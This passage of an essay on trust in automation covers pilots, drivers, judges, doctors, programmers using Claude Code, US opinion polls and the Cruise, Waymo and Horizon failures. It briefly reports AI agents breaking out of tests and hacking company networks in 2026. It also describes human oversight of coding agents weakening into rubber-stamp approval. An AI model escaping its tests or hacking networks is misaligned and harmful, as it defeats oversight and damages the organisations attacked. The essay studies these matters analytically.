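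Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The interviews took place in the first year of a study that the Air Force planned to run for four years, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, partly because it had saved lives, but they stayed somewhat sceptical and tended to blame its faults on hardware. The Air Force Research Laboratory has since credited the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

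With so few saves, most pilots must have learned of them from other people, whereas participants in the milk-plant experiments built up trust by watching the machine themselves. A good reputation may therefore create much of the trust that a good record would, at least when colleagues can describe exactly what the machine did. The pilots also had no reason to wonder about the system's purpose, since it does one thing and they would all want it done.

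Interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour. They can't show how often pilots switched the system off, or whether pilots flew lower because they had it. Ho and colleagues did find that a display showing when an activation was close could change how pilots fly. If the display encouraged pilots to fly nearer the limit, they would lose some of the safety the system adds.

### Drivers

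Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT filmed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten had a Volvo that could steer and control its speed, and ten had a car that controlled only its speed. By the end, drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove the car themselves.

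The institute later had 14 people drive a Tesla for a month. The car reminded drivers to pay attention if it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and together they triggered nearly 4,000 reminders. They got better at responding before the reminders became more urgent, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. They had apparently learned how little they needed to do to keep the reminders from escalating.

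These samples are small, but the results agree with the 1993 flight simulation, in which people with other tasks stopped noticing the failures of a steady machine. The drivers weren't assigned a second task but found their own. The videos don't show how much the drivers trusted the car, since someone who picks up a phone on an empty motorway may just be bored.

### Judges

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score that estimated how likely certain convicted defendants were to reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to *HDSI's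 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), an announcement of a lecture by Stevenson.

In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Something similar happened in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Releases rose a little and then fell back as judges returned to their old habits (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018).

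Virginia's judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, which explains at least part of what looks like algorithm aversion. Young defendants often had high scores because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less to blame. A judge could therefore think the score perfectly accurate and still depart from it, because it leaves out something she is supposed to consider.

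Laboratory experiments on forecasting mostly pay participants for accuracy, so an experimenter can fairly call it a mistake when they depart from a better forecast. To call a sentencing decision a mistake, researchers would need to know what the judge was trying to achieve, and the records don't contain that.

### Doctors

At the end of 2021, four colonoscopy centres in Poland started using an AI to detect polyps. They then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied the examinations done without it. According to The Hospitalist, the study compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

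The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 226 of 795 (28.4%) to 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

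It is less clear that the AI caused the drop in detection. The random assignment began only after the AI arrived, so it can't rule out other changes between the two periods. One such change was workload. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 with the AI and 648 without. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever tools they had. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, less than they had found without it in the first period. If the AI helps at all, something else probably got worse too, such as the time available or the mix of patients.

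Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation, because the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. According to Scientific American, the team suggests that people who use such tools all the time become less motivated and focused when they have to work without them. If so, the skill might return quickly once a doctor expected no help. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI completely and measuring detection every month. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

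### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might erode skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand is out of practice when the time comes to take over. By then something unusual has gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than normal running does. Someone who has only been watching may also have a poor idea of what the plant was doing just before the failure.

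Better automation makes this worse because it fails less often and so gives operators less to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Loss of skill can also keep people relying on a machine after their trust in it has fallen. In the milk-plant experiments, operators' use of the automatic controls depended on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation, so if both fall together, use may not fall.

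This example borrows the Polish detection rates. A doctor uses an AI whenever she expects to find adenomas in more patients with it than without it. At first she finds them in 28.4% of patients on her own and expects 30% with the AI, so she adopts it for an expected gain of 1.6 points. A year later, her unaided rate has fallen to 22.4%. She has also seen the AI miss several growths, and now expects only 25% with it. She would have rejected the AI at the start if she had expected so little from it. But her expected gain is now 2.6 points, so she has more reason to use it than when she adopted it.

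This assumes that she knows how much worse she has become. If she still believed she could find adenomas in 28.4% of patients alone, she would switch the AI off and find them in 22.4%. Periodically testing people without the system would help them avoid this mistake, and their employers would also learn whether anyone could still do the job if the system failed.

### Programmers who delegate to agents

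Programmers may be the best group for studying how people hand work to a capable AI, because many of them use AI agents for hours a day and the software records what they do. Anthropic's Claude Code writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked before each action by default, though users could let it proceed without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts "experienced" at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

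Anthropic thinks users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be an exception to the usual laboratory finding that people check a machine less as they come to trust it. However, someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions may only replace refusals that users would have made when they were approving each step.

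Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from cautious people leaving. Suppose that 30 of 90 new users let the agent run freely in half of their sessions, and the other 60 do so in 5%. The average is 20%. If 52 of the cautious users then quit, the average rises to 40.5%, even though none of the remaining users have changed their behavior. So many departures seem unlikely, but a smaller number could account for part of the rise. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise comes from departures.

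The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the longest 0.1%) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that familiarity or more ambitious tasks, as well as greater ability, led people to let the agent work for longer.

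People who approve each step an AI agent takes are not necessarily supervising it carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. That could be reasonable if nearly all the actions were harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

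Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, and is what one would expect from the earlier work on complacency. Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed before starting work. A plan is presumably easier to judge than a long command, and rejecting it early saves more effort.

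(Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have used the automated check unless the user chose otherwise. Automatic approval in later records will therefore say less about what users prefer.)

Expertise seems to make people delegate more to an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. When users seemed expert in the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. In the laboratory, by contrast, national security professionals gave advice little weight. This may be because experts weigh advice against their own judgement, whereas an agent carries that judgement out. Anthropic used its own model to rate users' expertise, partly by how precise their instructions were, and precise instructions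 may themselves lead to more actions.

Experience with a particular project may instead lead people to review agents' work more closely. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Core developers, who will probably have to deal with any mistakes, reviewed the agents' work in more depth, while occasional contributors tended to accept it even when checks were incomplete.

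Knowing about an agent's failures may not be enough to make people check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more requests to get through.

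### A company that told its programmers to use AI

Individual users can at least choose how far to rely on an agent. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each completed per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

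Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. The share of all pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that went without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the number without human review must have grown roughly ninefold. By the same arithmetic, the number that people did review more than doubled.

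Workload is a better explanation for this than growing trust in AI-written code. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging. Reviewers who trusted the AI's code more than their colleagues' would presumably have checked it less and passed it faster.

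The company's managers chose to let automated reviewers take over much of the work, which is reliance regardless of what the programmers thought. It is hard to say whether it was over-reliance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and the study by He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how easy the code was to maintain.

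### What usage records leave out

A programmer who thinks the agent writes bad code might still use it all day because her manager counts her pull requests, and no one could tell this from the company's records or Anthropic's. When use rises under a mandate, a researcher also can't tell how much of the increase people would have chosen on their own.

Output changed little when the company announced its target, and rose mainly after each developer started using AI and as they used it more. That doesn't look like developers just trying to look productive to management, but the target may still be the reason many of them started using it.

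People who distrust a system most may also never appear in the data. Anthropic's records include nobody who refused to install Claude Code. The main estimates in the study by He and colleagues do include the output of 113 developers, out of 564, who never adopted the tools, but nobody asked them why. Early adopters had also been far more productive than their colleagues before they started using the tools, so their behavior may be a poor guide to what the rest would do.

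Long-term users appear to differ most from laboratory participants in how they react to errors. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen an algorithm perform became less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than they did. Programmers often see their coding agents fail, and mostly keep using them. But the participants could reject the algorithm with no extra work, because they had already made their own forecasts or would be making them anyway. A programmer who rejects the agent has to write the code herself, and after relying on the agent she may be slower at it than she used to be.

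A company could find out how much of the reliance comes from trust by asking the same programmers every month how much they trust the agent, including those who don't use it, and comparing their answers with the usage records. It could also suspend the target for a randomly chosen half of its teams. If trust fell but use stayed the same in both halves, the target would not be keeping people reliant, and lost skill or convenience would be more likely reasons.

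## What surveys say about trust in AI

Pollsters can ask people what they think of AI, which usage records don't show. In the United States, more and more people say they use AI, but few say they trust it much.

Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked how often they thought they could trust information generated by AI. 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. In Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted eleven months earlier, 22% said most or almost all of the time. Between the two polls, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

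Changes to the questionnaire may explain part of the rise in use. In 2025, the list of activities was different, and interviewers skipped it for anyone who said they never used AI tools. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) is better evidence of a rise, because NORC asked Americans the same question three times in 2025. The share who said they never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November.

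Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust striking. But people can sensibly look something up with a tool they trust only some of the time, if mistakes would do little harm or they check the answers that matter. The 21% figure doesn't show that people's trust is poorly calibrated either, since "only some of the time" may accurately describe how often a particular person gets reliable answers.

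People who use AI more trust it more. In 2025, 43% of those who used it very often trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used it. Wider use might therefore raise overall trust, but only slightly. If 6% of adults went from never using AI to using it very often, and became as trusting as other frequent users, overall trust would rise by 6% of the 32-point difference, or about 2 points, which is too small to detect reliably with two polls of this size.

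### Flat trust and rising ability

AI improved a lot between the two polls. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on this index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which would be nearly 14 points in the eleven months between the polls. For comparison, the best score rose 16.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024.

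If ability alone earned trust, we would expect trust to have risen somewhat after so much progress. The lack of an increase suggests that ability isn't enough, but this comparison isn't a proper test. The index follows the best models, while many people know AI from free chatbots or the summaries above their search results. Much of the progress was also on difficult problems that few people give an AI. Users may also have come to expect more, so a mistake they would have forgiven in 2025 annoyed them in 2026. The answer options are also coarse, so someone whose estimate of AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 85% might have said "most of the time" in both years.

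A real test would follow the same people for a year, record which models they used and which mistakes they noticed, and compare those who got a better model with those who did not.

### The question about medical scans

The 2026 poll also asked people whom they would rely on to read medical scans "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human". Most people (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone.

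Brian O'Neill, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, sees this as a sign of distrust in AI. That reading seems too strong, since 84% chose an option that included AI. Many people probably assumed that two readers would catch each other's mistakes, and nothing in the question suggested otherwise. Few patients would know that, in experiments, humans and AI working together have on average done worse than the better of the two working alone.

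It would be more informative to tell respondents that the AI alone is right in 95% of cases and the human and AI together in 90%, then ask the same question. Anyone who still chose the combination would be giving up accuracy to keep a human involved. The poll also didn't specify who would decide when the human and the AI disagreed, which is when the choice matters.

### Trust in the answers and trust in the people behind them

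The 2026 poll also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. That question is close to what Lee and See call purpose, while the question about information is closer to performance. Answers to both questions vary with how much people say they know about AI.

| Self-described knowledge of AI | Trust its information most or almost all of the time | Say its developers do not represent their interests | Say they don't know enough to judge its developers |
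|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 25% | 64% | 27% |
| A good amount | 26% | 55% | 36% |
| Just some | 19% | 43% | 50% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 29% | 69% |

People who think they know a lot about AI trust its answers more, but are also more likely to say that its developers do not represent them. This may be mainly because they are readier to give an opinion, rather than because knowledge makes people more hostile to the developers. Nearly everyone who had an opinion of the developers had a negative one, even among those who thought they knew hardly anything about AI.

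The same thing seems to have happened over time. Between the two polls, the share who said the developers did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. Only 5% felt represented in each year.

Views of AI also differ by age. Adults born from 1997 onwards were more likely than baby boomers to trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (26% against 15%). But in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Young adults have also lost trust in the businesses that use AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds with at least some trust in them fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Among all adults in the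 same survey, 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reported.

Americans also doubt AI companies' motives. When CBS News (2026) asked in May why these companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make people's tasks easier.

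### Trust in government

Distrust of the companies leads many people to want government controls, but they don't expect the government to do the job well. In the May poll, two-thirds thought government policies would certainly or probably fail to make sure AI is used appropriately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

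Some of this doubt has little to do with AI. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. The question is worded too differently to compare these figures directly with the 21% who mostly trust AI's information, but low trust is not limited to AI.

These polls suggest that a law against helping a dangerous AI would be popular, and that many voters doubt they will get an effective law.

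### AI acting on its own

Someone can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what more independent systems might do. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most respondents to a September CBS News/YouGov poll worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Even more worried about people using AI to harm others.

How many people appear to fear a catastrophe depends heavily on the question:

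- 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out at the end of September.
- 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.
- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News.

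These figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be concerned about it and agree that it could happen, without calling the risk high. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

### After the summer's incidents

The autumn polls followed a summer of reports that AI agents had hacked into companies' computer networks. Answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated don't show that these reports changed people's minds. The 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was roughly the same as in August 2025. About half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI in April 2026 and again in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, though that question measures trust in politicians more than trust in AI.

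This is weak evidence that the incidents had no effect. A person who already believed in 2025 that AI *could* get out of control would give the same answer after watching it happen, even if they had become much more alarmed. Opinion could also have changed and changed back within the fourteen months. It would have been far better to ask people in June, and again in September, how likely they thought AI was to get out of control.

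In the ABC poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for job losses and 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. News of the incidents may have raised the hacking figure, but without an earlier figure it's impossible to tell by how much.

### National differences

Americans are less trusting of AI than people in many other countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so the gap between use and trust extends beyond the United States. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

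People in emerging economies also reported more training in AI and more benefits from it. Good experiences may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to take training and notice benefits. Differences between AI systems probably explain little of the gap in trust, because people in many of these countries use the same few chatbots.

Some of the difference may also come from survey methods. Online surveys miss people without internet access, so in poorer countries their samples are younger, more urban and better educated than the population. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements, whatever the topic. Researchers could check for this tendency by asking the same people how much they trust doctors, banks and newspapers.

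### Why answers about "AI" predict behaviour poorly

Someone who says they distrust "AI" might be thinking of a chatbot, a military drone or the company that turned down their loan application, so their answer is a poor guide to what they would do with any one of these. In Quinnipiac University Poll's 2025 survey, 53% were comfortable with AI helping the police to identify suspects, but only 30% with companies using it to screen job applications and 23% with it being used on health insurance claims. Even within medicine, people distinguish between tasks. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 81% wanted their healthcare provider to tell them if AI was making a diagnosis, and 56% if it was scheduling an appointment.

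How trusting people seem can also depend on the question. In February, 35% of people told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI a fair amount or more, well above the 21% who said a month later that they trusted its information at least most of the time. A month is too short for opinion to have changed that much.

Many of the answers also come from people with little experience of AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Some will change their minds if they try it, and others will use it because their employer tells them to.

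Surveys also rarely mention the alternatives to AI, which often decide whether people use it. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that only 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had relied on it for important health decisions without consulting a professional. The 51% probably describes only people who use AI, since only 20% of adults told Quinnipiac's interviewers two months later that they had ever used it for medical advice. Even so, people who dislike the idea of AI in a clinic may ask a chatbot when the clinic is closed.

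Likewise, 80% of the Americans in the March poll said they would be unwilling to have a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. In the experiment with AI managers, however, people stayed motivated despite the lower pay. People can turn down an imaginary job without consequence, but someone whose employer brings in an AI supervisor would have to change jobs to avoid it.

### Asking about superintelligence

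These problems are worse in surveys about a hypothetical superintelligence, because nobody has used one and respondents have to imagine it. When a reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, about AI, he mentioned the film *Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A respondent with that film in mind is answering a different question from one who pictures a better version of ChatGPT. Experiments like the ones with OmegaAI reduce this problem by giving everyone the same description, but they still measure reactions to a written description rather than to a real system.

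Such surveys are more useful for learning what people want their governments to do beforehand, since voters can act on those opinions now. In the CBS News poll in September, very few people wanted to stop AI development completely, and more wanted to slow it down. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These answers seem to reflect reluctant reliance on AI more than resistance to it.

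Pollsters could test how strongly people resist superintelligence by asking, for example, whether they would still support a ban if it raised their taxes by $500 a year, or if China refused to join. Opposition to local data centres is a poor measure of this resistance. In March, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community, but the interviewers offered opponents only three possible reasons (electricity costs, water use and noise), so the answers can't be used to estimate how much of the opposition came from distrust of AI.

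Surveys are least useful for predicting how many people would help a dangerous AI. In the earlier example of 500 people deciding independently, the result depended heavily on whether each had a 1% or a 2% chance of agreeing. In a poll of 2,000 adults, 1% is 20 people, and another 20 who misheard the question or answered as a joke would double the estimate. Most people who would help probably wouldn't say so in a poll, because they don't yet know what the AI would offer them.

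## Three cases of trust tested by failure

Pollsters have to ask people how they would react if a machine failed. After a real failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct who knew about it, what they told others and who stopped using the machine. Such records exist for robotaxis in California, the British Post Office's accounting system, and the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026.

### Cruise

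Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's trouble with regulators was largely about the 20 feet its car dragged the woman. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, as Rogerson reports in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). They found that Cruise staff had meant to play regulators the full video of the crash, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, according to Fortune (2024). Even when the whole video played, nobody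 from Cruise pointed out that the car was dragging the woman. Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise showed journalists an incomplete version because it was fixated on blaming the human driver.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because, according to Self Drive News, the company had failed to disclose details of the crash. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended permits, and the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

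Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception, as SiliconANGLE reported in *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). But in November 2024, in a deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The next month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

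### The crash or the concealment

When it suspended Cruise's permits, the Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension came 22 days after the crash, but some officials may not have realised until later that the car had dragged the woman. The delay therefore doesn't show that they would have tolerated the accident if Cruise had given a full account on the first day.

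Still, concealment makes every figure a robotaxi company has supplied less useful, whereas a crash reveals a fault that engineers may be able to fix. Regulators learn most of what they know about the company from the company itself. Suppose it has reported ten serious incidents in a year, and officials assume that those are all of them. If they then discover that it left out the worst part of one, they have to wonder about the other nine, and about incidents it never mentioned. If they conclude that only half of all incidents reach them, their estimate doubles to 20, although the cars are driving exactly as before.

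General Motors' decision to close the service is harder to attribute to the loss of permits. Even with the permits, the service would have faced high costs and strong competitors, the most successful of which was Waymo. But it would also have had another year of fares and experience.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). By May 2026 it operated in San Francisco and 11 other US regions, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026).

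Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

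However, Waymo calculates these figures itself, and they cover only crashes, so they exclude incidents such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. The next table lists some of the company's recent failures, as described by SFist, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

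| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Cars stalled across San Francisco during power cuts in December 2025 | Local criticism |
| A car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 | Two federal investigations |
| An empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026 and ended up in a creek | Recall of about 3,800 cars, and a temporary halt to service in the city |
| Cars drove onto closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times by June 2026 | Recall of 3,871 cars |
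| A series of incidents in construction zones led to action by California in November 2026 | A state ban on freeway driving, after which Waymo left freeways throughout the US |

The officials mostly restricted the function that had failed. California took Waymo off freeways but let it keep driving on city streets, which is close to Lee and See's advice that trust should be specific to a function. Cruise, however, lost its permission to run any driverless cars.

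Openness may explain part of the difference. Waymo told Motor1 that it had itself notified state and federal regulators of the construction-zone problem. But none of the incidents in the table was as gruesome as the Cruise crash. Waymo says the car in Santa Monica had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 by the time it touched the child. Waymo also had a much longer record to weigh against its failures. To separate these effects, we would need a case where a company told officials about an equally gruesome crash the same day, or one where a company hid a minor fault.

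Two companies can't support more than a guess, but the evidence suggests that the crash was bad enough for Cruise to lose some of its freedom however it behaved. Its concealment probably turned a serious fault into a reason to distrust the whole company.

Waymo's credibility has suffered over school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, and that the district said at least five came after Waymo had reported a fix. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Its earlier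 claim may have been honest, but officials now have good reason to test its next fix themselves.

The San Francisco power cuts exposed a different weakness. When traffic lights failed, the cars all sent requests at once for human staff to confirm how to proceed, and the staff could not keep up. Human oversight that works for occasional problems can therefore fail when many machines meet the same problem at the same time.

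### Horizon

Subpostmasters run most British post offices and are responsible for the money in their branches. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Solicitors Journal puts the number at over 700 for 2000 to 2015. The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, and the higher figure probably also includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

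A change in the law made this easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer was working properly before a court could consider a statement it had produced. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this rule repealed because prosecutions might fail on its technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended this in 1997, and Parliament agreed. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

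This presumption is unsafe even for a system that is nearly always right, because such a system can still be wrong about most of the people it incriminates. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal from their branches in a given year, and the software detects all of them. It also shows a false shortfall in 0.5% of the honest branches, or about 50. The software is right about 99.5% of branches, yet about 71% of the people with a shortfall are innocent. A court that presumes the software is right because it usually is will convict most of these innocent people.

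The same problem arises with rare diseases and faulty alarms. It was so harmful here because the presumption left the accused to find the fault. The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was working. Solicitors Journal notes that subpostmasters could blame the computer but could not show that it had caused the shortfalls.

### Why the convictions continued

Some of the evidence was in the conviction figures. Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, about 8 a year, and says the vast majority of them came after Horizon first went into use in 1996. From 1999 to 2015 there were more than 50 a year. Subpostmasters are unlikely to have become so much less honest just as they got new software.

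However, a good accounting system would also catch thefts that the old paper records had missed, so anyone who already trusted Horizon could count each new conviction as another success. To tell whether Horizon was catching thefts or making errors, somebody had to check the shortfalls against evidence from outside the system, for example by looking for the missing money in the subpostmasters' bank accounts.

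The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, as it recalls in *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Courts kept convicting people for another six years. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants investigating Horizon, and closed its mediation scheme. It then spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in the High Court that Horizon was to blame.

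The Post Office owned the software's records, brought many of the prosecutions and claimed to be the victim of the thefts. Admitting a fault in one case would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction, so each new conviction gave it more reason to deny the next fault. This resembles the way dependence makes a machine hard to switch off, except that by admitting Horizon's errors the Post Office would have lost its position in court, not the use of the software.

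Excessive trust in the computer is therefore only part of the explanation. Many judges and jurors probably did trust it, but the law required them to presume that it worked, and they saw little evidence that it didn't. Some people at the Post Office may have kept relying on Horizon's figures after they stopped trusting them. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, a problem that teaching juries about automation bias would not have solved.

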